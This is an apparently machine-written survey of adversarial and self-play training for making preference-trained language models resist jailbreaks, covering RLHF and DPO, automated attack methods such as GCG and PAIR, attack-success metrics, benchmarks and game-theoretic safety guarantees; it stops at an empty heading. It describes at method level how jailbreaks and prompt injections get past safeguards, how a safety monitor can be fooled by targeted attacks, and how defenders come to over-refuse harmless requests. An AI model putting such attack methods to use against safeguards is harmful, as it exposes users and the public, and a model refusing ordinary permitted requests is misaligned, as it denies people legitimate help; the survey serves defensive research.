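# Adversarial and Multi-Agent Training for the Robustness of Preference-Trained Language Models

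## Preference training, attacks and how robustness is measured

Adversarial and multi-agent training is a family of methods for making AI assistants harder to manipulate. These assistants are large language models, neural networks that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Their developers have tuned them on judgements about which of two responses is better. This preference training makes a model more helpful and gets it to refuse certain requests, but people can still get around it with specially crafted inputs. In adversarial training, developers expose the model, called the defender, to such inputs while it is still learning. In the multi-agent versions, a second model, the attacker, writes the inputs, and a judge (another model or a classifier) scores the outcome. This is called co-training if the attacker and defender keep adapting to each other, and self-play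 if one model plays both parts.

How robust a preference-trained model appears depends partly on its training and partly on how it is tested. The same model can resist nearly every attack in one test and almost none in another.

### How preference training works

The standard method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. Then they had the model produce four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked the responses. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

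The comparisons train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The link between numbers and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let two responses to the same prompt have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$. The probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

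where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference in reward matters. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices people actually made become as probable as possible under this formula.

The resulting reward model is a fairly rough measure of human preferences. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels they had not been trained on with about 70% accuracy.

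In the last stage the reward model stands in for the contractors. The language model, written $\pi_\theta$, answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, PPO) shifts $\pi_\theta$ towards answers that score well. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

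Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the new model's distribution over responses moves away from that of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and that without the penalty the language model could drift away from such text or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

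This objective has an exact solution, which is useful for thinking about robustness:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big),$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the old model was equally likely to refuse a harmful request or to comply, and the reward model scores refusal one point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$ the odds of refusal become about 7 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ they become about 22,000 to 1. In neither case does the harmful answer disappear: for any finite reward, the optimum reweights what the old model could already produce and deletes none of it.

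Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets to the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. When they put this into the Bradley-Terry formula, the awkward constant $Z(x)$ cancelled, which left a loss that one can compute directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, $y_w$ and $y_l$. Let $h(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which measures how far training has raised the probability of a response above its starting value. DPO then minimises the average, over all the pairs, of

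$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big).$$

Each step of direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as simpler to implement and more stable to train. Whether training uses DPO or a separate reward model, a language model with a written rubric can compare the responses in place of people.

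### Why it fails on unfamiliar inputs

Both objectives are averages over $\mathcal{D}$, so prompts unlike those in $\mathcal{D}$ contribute nothing to them, and the model's behaviour on such prompts depends on what happens to carry over from training. The InstructGPT prompts came mostly from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a web page. Over 96% of the data was English, and nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended text generation. Ouyang and colleagues also prioritised helpfulness over avoiding harm when the two conflicted during training. These choices are unsurprising for a first product, but they leave an adversary many ways to attack the model.

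*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. A model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make refusal conflict with the other two. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in an unusual encoding or format without having learned to refuse it in that form. The paper used both ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which had been trained to refuse such requests. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the prompts evaluated, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own safety testing.

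The success of attacks built on a hypothesis is decent evidence for it, but doesn't show what happens inside the network. *Jailbroken* also argues that scale alone will not help, because a bigger model still has the conflicting objectives and has more capabilities that safety training can miss. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the reasons for these failures "insufficiently understood" and gave the same two factors as the prominent explanation.

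People had to devise these attacks by hand. The same month, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an automated method. An algorithm searched for strings that got past the safeguards of small open models, and the same strings then worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers could not access. Success rates reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude.

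Those models are long obsolete, but the weakness persists. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) describe state-of-the-art models as still "far from robust" against attacks that adapt to them. They attribute this partly to the fixed preference dataset, which leaves a model open to any attack the dataset omits.

### Training against the worst case

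If the trouble is that training minimises an average, one obvious response is to minimise the worst case. Researchers on image classification had worked this out years earlier. Tiny changes to an image, invisible to a person, could make a network mislabel it, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as a single problem:

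$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $L$ the loss, which is high when the network gets the label wrong. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as altering each pixel by at most a small amount. The inner maximum is the attack, the most damaging allowed change $\delta$ to the image, and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, one finds a damaging $\delta$ by following the gradient of the loss, updates the network on the altered image, and repeats.

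The formula's appeal is its guarantee that, if the inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed change to that image fools the network, whoever the attacker is. Mądry and colleagues could not prove that gradient search finds the true maximum, but when they restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images, the resulting losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept over 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR10, a harder set of small colour photographs.

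Text upsets nearly every part of this. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, point out that someone attacking a chatbot has no original input to stay close to. Any string will do if the harmful output follows. A rough text version of the objective would be

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{b}\Big[\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}} L(\theta, x, b)\Big],$$

where $b$ is a harmful behaviour, $\mathcal{X}$ is every possible prompt, and $L$ is high when the model exhibits $b$. Training on images makes a network's output change smoothly around each example. Training on this objective has to remove certain outputs altogether, wherever the prompt comes from. A model that refused everything would also solve it perfectly, so any usable scheme needs a further term that rewards helpful answers.

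The search for attacks is also harder for text than for images. Tokens, unlike pixels, cannot change by small amounts, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which substitution might help. Mazeika and colleagues report that the algorithm of Zou and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor to produce one attack on a small model of 7 billion parameters. Training requires thousands of attacks, so it can approximate the inner maximum only poorly, and a low training loss is little evidence of robustness to attacks the search did not reach. This is the main reason for using a trained attacker to do the search, which turns the problem into a game between two players.

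Zou and colleagues observed that developers of vision systems almost never use these defences, because they are expensive, lower accuracy on ordinary images, and usually work only against a narrow class of attack.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the main attack methods

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model by writing a prompt to get something the developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in material the assistant reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the assistant acts on them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, add that jailbreaks mostly concern content harmful to the public, while injections aim at particular people, for example by leaking their data or deleting their files.

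During training, a judge can often recognise a successful jailbreak from the response alone. To recognise a successful injection, it also needs to know what the user asked for, because an action such as sending an email can be harmless in itself. Teaching a defender to refuse dangerous topics also doesn't teach it whose instructions to follow, which it needs to know to resist injections.

A handful of automated attacks recur in the experiments:

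- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the algorithm of Zou and colleagues, uses the model's gradients to pick token substitutions that make compliance more likely.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite a request repeatedly in the light of the target's replies.
- TAP does the same but explores several lines of rewriting as a tree and prunes the unpromising ones.
- AutoDAN starts from jailbreaks that people wrote and evolves them with a genetic algorithm.
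- X-Teaming uses cooperating language-model agents to plan and steer a conversation over many turns.

GCG needs access to the model's weights, while PAIR and TAP only need to send prompts and read replies. Testing a model with only one attack can greatly underestimate its vulnerability. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) tested a DPO-trained open model, Tulu 2, on 159 harmful behaviours and found that GCG succeeded on 52% of them and PAIR on 95%. GCG's output is also mostly gibberish, which a simple filter for improbable text can catch, so Paulus and colleagues trained only against attacks in natural language.

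### Counting failures

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). Mazeika and colleagues define it for a behaviour $b$, an attack method $g$ and a target model $f$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(b,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,b\big),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the prompts that $g$ produced and the judge $c$ returns 1 if the response exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. This is a rate per attempt. Many experiments count per behaviour instead, and record a failure if any one of several attempts gets through.

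The success rate per attempt and the success rate per behaviour can differ widely. If ten attempts are made at each of 100 behaviours and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per behaviour is also 5% if all the successes fall on five behaviours, but 50% if they fall on 50 different behaviours. When attempts succeed independently and with equal probability, the two rates are related as follows.

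| Success per attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | nearly 100% |

Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only a guide. But chatbot users can usually try again after a failure, so the per-behaviour figure is closer to their actual chance of success. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, PAIR succeeded against an older GPT-4 on 79% of behaviours, with an average of fewer than ten queries per success.

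An attack method may also find only one distinct success. *WildTeaming at Scale* therefore reports a stricter score, which averages the rates at which a method finds one, two, three, four and five distinct successes within 30 tries. A method that always finds one but never a second scores 20%. AutoDAN, which succeeded on 94% of behaviours against Tulu 2 by the ordinary count, scored 20%. The stricter score is probably more relevant when choosing an attack method to train a defender against, since the defender learns little from near-copies of one attack.

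All of these figures also depend on the judge. An early method that needed little compute was to search the response for stock refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of a list that included "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "illegal". This rule can count gibberish as a successful attack and miss a full set of harmful instructions that contains the word "illegal". Mazeika and colleagues compared judges with human labels and found that phrase matching agreed with people 70% of the time, GPT-4 88%, and a classifier they had trained for the purpose 93%. They also found that changing the number of tokens the model generates for judging could move a phrase-matching ASR by up to 30 percentage points. Earlier papers had not standardised this number, so comparing their headline results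 is of very little use.

Using a judge in training creates another problem, because the attacker and defender both learn its quirks. Mazeika and colleagues found several papers that had evaluated an attack on the same metric it optimised, and they supply one classifier for development and another for the final test. Paulus and colleagues have their judge pick the better of two responses instead of scoring each one, reasoning that language models compare responses more reliably than they assign absolute scores.

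### Benchmarks, fixed tests and adaptive attacks

Five collections of prompts come up repeatedly:

- HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 harmful behaviours, from cybercrime to misinformation, with a standard procedure for attacking models and judging the results.
- WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale*, has 262,000 prompt-response pairs for safety training, and later work also uses its prompt types for testing.
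- WildGuardTest is a human-labelled set of harmful and harmless prompts, some plain and some in the style of jailbreaks.
- DAN, short for "do anything now", is a collection of jailbreak templates that users had shared online.
- XSTest consists mainly of safe prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

HarmBench provides behaviours to elicit, and the tester provides the attack. A set such as DAN contains finished prompts, and running it unchanged is a fixed test. Fixed tests are easy to run and repeat, but their prompts worked on some earlier model, and a newer defender may have been trained on them or on similar prompts. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the particular defender being tested and adjusts the attack to it.

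Any ASR is a lower bound on how badly a model can fail, because a different attack or a larger budget might find weaknesses that the test missed. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models, and every model did poorly against at least one of them. Nasr and colleagues provide stronger evidence, using adaptive attacks to bypass 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

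### Why a low attack rate can mislead

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Milder over-refusal, where a model refuses some harmless prompts, is common because harmful and harmless prompts share vocabulary and a defender can learn to refuse based on those words. XSTest measures over-refusal by counting how many of its safe prompts a model refuses.

Adversarial training can also make a model refuse too much. If every elaborate role-play prompt in the training data contains a harmful request, the simplest rule for the model to learn is to refuse elaborate role-play. The WildJailbreak dataset guards against this with four groups of prompts: plain harmful requests, jailbreak versions of them, plain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. In its creators' training experiments, a model needed all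 four to resist attacks without refusing too much.

ASR alone is not enough to compare defenders, because it doesn't count refusals of harmless prompts. Suppose defender A has an ASR of 2% and refuses 30% of harmless borderline prompts, while defender B has an ASR of 6% and refuses 4% of them. If a million requests include 1,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless borderline prompts, A gives 40 fewer harmful responses than B but refuses 2,600 more harmless requests. That trade-off may be good if the 40 responses concern biological weapons and poor if they are mildly offensive jokes.

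## Theory: what an equilibrium would guarantee

Training an attacker and a defender together sets up a two-player game. If both improve until neither can gain by changing its own strategy alone, they have reached a Nash equilibrium. Several groups have tried to show, with short proofs, that the defender is then safe. How much these proofs establish depends on the reward the judge assigns to each response and on which kind of equilibrium the players reach.

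### The zero-sum game and its theorem

The version that later papers build on comes from Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. Their method, Self-RedTeam, has one language model play both attacker and defender. The game behind it lasts one round. An attacker with strategy $\pi_A$ picks a prompt $y_A$. The defender, with strategy $\pi_D$, reads the prompt and gives a response $y_D$. The judge then pays the defender an amount $r(y_A,y_D)$ between −1 and 1, and the attacker receives the negative of that amount, which makes the game zero-sum:

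$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\; V(\pi_A,\pi_D).$$

$V$ is the defender's average payoff when the two strategies are played against each other. The payoff is −1 for an unsafe response and at least 0 for a safe one. A bare refusal gets exactly 0 because it is safe but useless.

In Theorem 1, Liu and colleagues prove by contradiction that at a Nash equilibrium $(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)$ the defender's response to every possible prompt scores at least 0, and so is safe. Suppose the equilibrium defender responds unsafely to some prompt $y^0$. An attacker who always sent $y^0$ would give the defender a score of −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so $V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)\le -1$. But a defender who refused everything would score 0 against the same attacker, so the defender could gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is an equilibrium.

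The argument relies on four things:

- The players have reached an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues are explicit that the theorem does not promise that training gets there.
- The judge is right. "Safe" here means that the judge paid at least 0, so a harmful response that the judge misreads as harmless counts as safe.
- Refusal is always available and never pays less than 0.
- The attacker can send any prompt at all. The actual attacker is a language model that rewrites requests in natural language, and a KL penalty keeps it close to its starting point. It is unlikely to produce the gibberish strings that GCG finds, so an equilibrium against it need not cover them.

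An approximate equilibrium still gives a guarantee, which weakens gradually as the approximation gets worse. Suppose neither player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching. The defender then scores at least $-\varepsilon$, since refusing everything would give it 0, and no single prompt can push its average payoff more than $\varepsilon$ below that. So it averages at least $-2\varepsilon$ on every prompt. However, nobody can measure $\varepsilon$, because it includes the gain open to the best possible attacker. Computing that gain means searching all prompts, which is the task the trained attacker was supposed to approximate. Liu and colleagues take a defender win rate that levels off near 100% as a sign that training has approached the region the theory predicts, but it could equally mean that this particular attacker has stopped finding new attacks.

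### A game with two prompts

An example with one harmful prompt, $h$, and one benign prompt, $b$, shows what the theorem does not determine. The defender either complies with or refuses each prompt.

| Prompt | Payoff for complying | Payoff for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| $h$ (harmful) | −1 | 0 |
| $b$ (benign) | +1 | 0 |

Suppose the attacker sends only $h$ and the defender refuses both prompts. The defender scores 0 and cannot do better, because the attacker never sends $b$ and the defender would lose a point by complying with $h$. The attacker cannot do better either, since the defender refuses every prompt. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, even though a defender that refuses everything is useless.

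A defender that refuses $h$ and complies with $b$ still scores 0 against an attacker who sends only $h$. The attacker has no reason to switch to $b$, because that would give the defender a point, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. The same is true of every defender in between, such as one that refuses $h$ and answers $b$ 30% of the time. The theorem holds for all of these equilibria and gives no reason to expect the useful defender.

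*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection in general form, showing that the payoffs of Theorem 1 allow equilibria ranging from a defender that always refuses to an "oracle" that gives the best safe response to everything. Always refusing is an equilibrium only against an attacker who leaves the defender no way to score above 0. However, the paper also shows that if an attacker changes its distribution over prompts by a total variation distance of $\delta$ (roughly, if it moves a share $\delta$ of its prompts elsewhere), any defender's payoff changes by at most $2\delta$. In the two-prompt game, an attacker who sends $b$ 1% of the time breaks the always-refuse equilibrium, but the defender gains only 0.01 points by learning to answer $b$, an incentive so small that a training algorithm could easily miss it.

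The same game helps clarify a dispute about how strong Theorem 1 is. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) remark in a footnote to *MAGIC* that the theorem guarantees safety "only in expectation", while the theorem itself claims a safe response to any prompt. The proof treats the defender's response to a prompt as one fixed text, but a language model samples its responses. If the defender has a third option on $b$, a harmful answer with a payoff of −1, and answers $b$ well half the time and harmfully half the time, its average payoff on $b$ is 0. The attacker then gains nothing by switching from $h$ to $b$, and the defender gains nothing by improving its answers to $b$, because it never sees that prompt. This is therefore an equilibrium, even though half the responses to $b$, a harmless question, are harmful.

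The theorem supports a claim between the two readings. On prompts that the equilibrium attacker sends, every response the defender might give is safe. On all other prompts, only the average payoff has to be at least 0. If the best safe response to such a prompt has payoff $g$, the defender can be unsafe with probability up to $g/(1+g)$. This bound is zero when the defender can do no better than refuse, and one half when a good answer would have a payoff of 1. Oddly, the prompts that lack full protection are the ones the defender could have answered helpfully.

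### Requiring a best response to every prompt

Wen and colleagues close this gap by asking for a stronger kind of equilibrium. Since the defender moves after seeing the prompt, each prompt opens a small decision problem of its own, called a subgame. A subgame perfect equilibrium requires the defender to choose optimally in every subgame, including those the attacker never brings about:

$$\pi_D^*(\cdot\mid y_A)\in\arg\max_{\pi_D(\cdot\mid y_A)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_D\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid y_A)}\big[r_D(y_A,y_D)\big]\quad\text{for every } y_A.$$

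Here $r_D$ is the defender's payoff, and a response is safe if $r_D\ge 0$. Their theorem states that if every prompt has some safe fallback, such as a refusal, then every response the defender gives with positive probability is safe, whatever the prompt. This holds because an expected payoff is a weighted average, so an optimal defender gives only responses that tie for the highest payoff. That payoff is at least as high as the fallback's, which is at least 0.

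In the two-prompt game, only the defender that refuses only $h$ meets this requirement. After $b$, complying well has a payoff of 1, so refusing is not optimal, and neither is answering harmfully half the time. The requirement therefore rules out the always-refuse equilibrium.

The stronger claim is correct, but training does not directly impose the condition it describes. Wen and colleagues call an exact subgame perfect equilibrium generally intractable for language models, so they approximate it by alternately training the defender on prompts from a frozen attacker and training the attacker against a frozen defender. Each round of defender training raises the average payoff over the frozen attacker's prompts. A prompt that this attacker never writes contributes nothing to that average, as with $b$ above. Whether the defender also responds optimally to such a prompt depends on generalisation,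 which the theorem does not cover.

### When the players' interests are not exactly opposed

Paulus and colleagues dropped the zero-sum assumption in their method, AdvGame, because it lets the attacker win too easily. If the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal of a harmful request. A defender trained against such an attacker learns little about real attacks.

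In AdvGame, each round starts from a seed request $s$ with a label $c$, harmful or benign. The attacker $\rho$ rewrites the seed as a prompt $x$, and the defender $\pi$ responds with $y$. On a harmful seed, the defender earns more for a better deflection, meaning safe information on a neighbouring subject, and the attacker earns more for compliance. On a benign seed the two preferences change places. The attacker therefore profits from making one kind of request look like the other, and gibberish earns it nothing. A rewrite that loses the seed's original meaning can never win. The defender's problem is

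$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(c,s),\;x\sim\rho(\cdot\mid c,s),\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[R_{\mathrm{def}}(c,s,x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big],$$

and the attacker's has the same form, with its own reward and reference model. The second term is the KL penalty familiar from preference training.

Paulus and colleagues then observe that the defender's problem splits into a separate problem for each prompt, and that the solutions do not depend on the attacker, because the attacker affects only how often each prompt comes up. Because of the KL penalty, each problem has exactly one solution, $\pi^*(y\mid c,s,x)$, which is the optimum of ordinary preference training with $R_{\mathrm{def}}$ as the reward.

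The attacker's best reply to this defender is also unique, so the game has a single equilibrium, in which the defender does not always refuse. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the optimal defender only reweights responses that the reference model could already produce. In the zero-sum theorems, unsafe responses can have zero probability at the optimum only because those games have no KL penalty, although the training they motivate does use one.

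The independence claim also assumes that the defender sees $c$ and $s$, because the solution above depends on them, but the deployed defender sees only $x$. Suppose the same prompt can come from a harmful or a benign seed, like a question about lethal doses that a nurse or a poisoner might ask. If a share $q$ of its appearances are harmful, and the payoff for complying is −1 in those cases and +1 in the others, then the average payoff for complying is $1-2q$, against 0 for refusing. The defender should comply if $q$ is below one half and refuse if it is above. The attacker controls $q$, so the defender's optimum depends on what the attacker does. An attacker who uses an innocent phrasing often enough will make the defender refuse innocent people who use the same phrasing.

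In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove a related impossibility result for conversations in which an attacker splits a harmful goal into questions that are each innocuous on their own. The same question may be useful to answer in one conversation but complete the harmful goal in another. A defender that sees only the current question cannot give any help in the first conversation without risking failure in the second. Letting the defender see a fixed number of recent messages does not solve this in general, because the detail that reveals the harmful goal may be further back. The single-round theorems can therefore apply to a chatbot only if the "prompt" means the entire conversation.

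### What the attacker is for

Except on ambiguous prompts, the attacker adds nothing to the guarantee in the ideal case. A defender that responds optimally to every prompt is safe against any attacker, and the proof of the stronger theorem does not involve the attacker's strategy. In principle, even a fixed attacker that typed at random would be enough, because it would send every possible prompt with some tiny probability, and an ideal learner would then learn the best response to each. Liu and colleagues write that fixing either player "nullifies the safety guarantee", which is true of their own proof because it needs an attacker that is free to switch to any prompt the defender handles badly.

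Real training is finite, so random prompts can miss rare weaknesses. Wen and colleagues, for example, train on 30,000 seed requests. If one prompt in a million exposes a weakness, 30,000 random draws have about a 3% chance of including such a prompt. An attacker rewarded for finding the weakness can produce these prompts often enough for the defender to learn to correct it.

Average accuracy is no substitute for this kind of search. *Reflections and Fragments* proves that, for any error rate above zero, there is a game in which a safety monitor errs no more often than that on typical conversations but fails every time against an attacker who aims for the error. The monitor misses the one dangerous conversation, which is rare in the test data, and the attacker always chooses it.

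On this view, the most important property of a trained attacker is how widely it searches, but the equilibrium theorems do not require it to search widely. In the two-prompt game, the attacker sends only $h$ in every Nash equilibrium. If there were a million harmful prompts instead of one, an attacker could send only a handful of them and still play optimally against a defender that refuses all million.

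### Extra rewards and the set of equilibria

The payoffs in Theorem 1 are simplified, and the rewards Liu and colleagues used in training have better properties. One term rewards the defender for a harmless response and penalises a harmful one. Another rewards it for refusing prompts the judge labels harmful and for not refusing prompts the judge labels benign. With a weight of one half on each term, the payoffs are as follows.

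| Judge's label for the prompt | Response | Harm term | Refusal term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +½ | +½ | +1 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | +½ | −½ | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −½ | −½ | −1 |
| Benign | Harmless answer | +½ | +½ | +1 |
| Benign | Refusal | +½ | −½ | 0 |
| Benign | Harmful answer | −½ | +½ | 0 |

Every prompt now has a response worth the full point. A perfect defender would score 1 against any attacker, so an equilibrium defender must score 1 against the equilibrium attacker. If it averaged less on any prompt, the attacker would switch to that prompt. Since 1 is the maximum, an average of 1 means that every response is right. An ordinary Nash equilibrium of this game therefore gives the guarantee for every response to every prompt, and always refusing is no longer an equilibrium. The criticism in *The Attacker in the Mirror* holds for the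 payoffs in the theorem but not for these. Liu and colleagues also start half of the attacker's rewrites from benign requests to stop the defender from refusing everything.

The last row of the table is a weak point. When the judge has labelled a prompt benign, the defender gets the same reward for a harmful answer as for a refusal. Neither would occur at an exact equilibrium. During training, however, the judge might mislabel a well-disguised attack as benign, and the defender would then have no reason to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. Giving the harm term more weight than the refusal term would remove the tie.

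Self-RedTeam also has rewards outside the zero-sum payoff. Both roles earn a bonus for following the required output format, and the attacker earns another if its rewrite keeps the seed's label, harmful or benign. Adding rewards like these can remove the safety guarantee. If the attacker in the two-prompt game gets a 3-point bonus for sending $b$, then against a defender that complies with everything, $b$ earns the attacker 2 points and $h$ only 1, so it always sends $b$. The defender does best by complying with $b$, and it gains nothing by refusing $h$ because it never receives it. Complying with everything is therefore an equilibrium.

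An extra payoff term does not change a player's best choices if it depends only on what the other player does. A term that depends on the player's own move can change those choices, and so can change the equilibria. Self-RedTeam's label bonus depends on the attacker's own move, but it is mostly harmless. Half the seeds are harmful and half are benign, so any prompt the attacker might want to send matches the label of some seeds, and the attacker loses nothing by sending it for those seeds.

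Liu and colleagues justify the extra rewards differently. They treat the rewards as a soft way of enforcing constraints on the players' strategies, and argue that Theorem 1 then holds "verbatim" for the constrained game. But one of these constraints is that the defender must not refuse benign prompts. This rules out the always-refusing defender that their proof uses for comparison, so the proof does not carry over unchanged. It can be repaired by adding the assumption that some permitted defender is safe on every prompt. The guarantee also becomes narrower, since it covers only the prompts that a permitted attacker can send.

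*Reflections and Fragments*, which has Mickel Liu, the first author of Self-RedTeam, among its authors, extends the always-refuse result to whole conversations. In its malicious game the defender loses a point if the conversation as a whole turns out harmful, and otherwise gets 0. Assuming that refusing throughout can't itself cause harm, a defender that refuses every message attains the highest possible score, and it is in equilibrium with any attacker. The paper's answer is to stop expecting usefulness to come out of the safety game. It considers only defenders that never fail, written $\mathcal{D}_0$, and looks among them for the one that is most helpful in the worst benign case:

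$$\max_{\sigma_D\in\mathcal{D}_0}\;\inf_{\omega\in\Omega_{\mathrm{ben}}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[B(\tau,\omega)\big].$$

Here $\sigma_D$ is the defender's strategy, $\omega$ is a benign user's purpose, $\tau$ is the conversation and $B$ measures how helpful it was. Always refusing satisfies the constraint but scores zero. This formulation expresses what developers want more directly than an equilibrium does, although no current model comes close to meeting its requirement of zero failures.

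### One set of weights in two roles

The theorems treat attacker and defender as separate players, but in Self-RedTeam the same weights, $\theta$, produce both. La Malfa and colleagues argue that this undermines the game, because the attacker cannot change without changing the defender too. Write $g_D$ for the direction in which training moves the weights to improve the defender, and $g_A$ for the direction that improves the attacker:

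$$g_D=\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_D\mid y_A)\big],\qquad g_A=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_A)\big].$$

Self-play follows both at once. La Malfa and colleagues expand the effect of a small defender update on the attacker and find that it depends on the inner product of the two gradients. The same expansion for a joint step of size $\eta$ gives

$$\text{defender's gain}\approx\eta\big(\|g_D\|^2+g_D\!\cdot g_A\big),\qquad \text{attacker's gain}\approx\eta\big(\|g_A\|^2+g_D\!\cdot g_A\big),$$

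where each gain is measured against a frozen copy of the old opponent. With separate weights, the product $g_D\cdot g_A$ drops out. With shared weights, a negative product means that the two roles get in each other's way and both learn more slowly. La Malfa and colleagues expect this outcome, and describe a model stuck in a "stagnant middle ground". A positive product would mean that each role helps the other. The algebra doesn't determine the sign.

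The paper also points out that when the defender resists an attack, the update makes the failed prompt less likely, so the model generates fewer of the prompts it can already handle. But a separate attacker would also generate fewer failed prompts as it learned to attack, so this part of the argument isn't a reason to separate the weights.

A bigger problem is the assumption that the two roles are the same policy, $\pi_A=\pi_D=\pi_\theta$. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker receives a seed and an instruction to rewrite it, while the defender receives the finished prompt and a different instruction. A footnote in *The Attacker in the Mirror* omits these inputs "without loss of generality", but they matter. If the model were a lookup table with a separate row for every input, the attacker and defender would always use different rows, the product of their gradients would be zero, and the game would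 have the same equilibria as one between two separate models. Sharing weights therefore doesn't by itself reduce the game to a model agreeing with itself. Any harm has to come from training a real network, in which different inputs use many of the same weights.

There is some evidence of such harm. Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalise the training signal separately for each role, which suggests that combining the two is easy to get wrong. When La Malfa and colleagues gave each role its own small set of added weights, their defender beat Self-RedTeam's on all five attack-success measures in a model with 3 billion parameters, but on only one of five with 14 billion. Larger networks may keep the roles apart more easily. However, the two methods also differ in how many weights they train, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the roles.

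Paulus and colleagues have a simpler and probably stronger objection to sharing. A model that can write harmful attacks when given the right instruction is unsafe as a defender, because a user might find that instruction. This would be true even if the gradients did not conflict.

### Behaviour that training suppresses but does not remove

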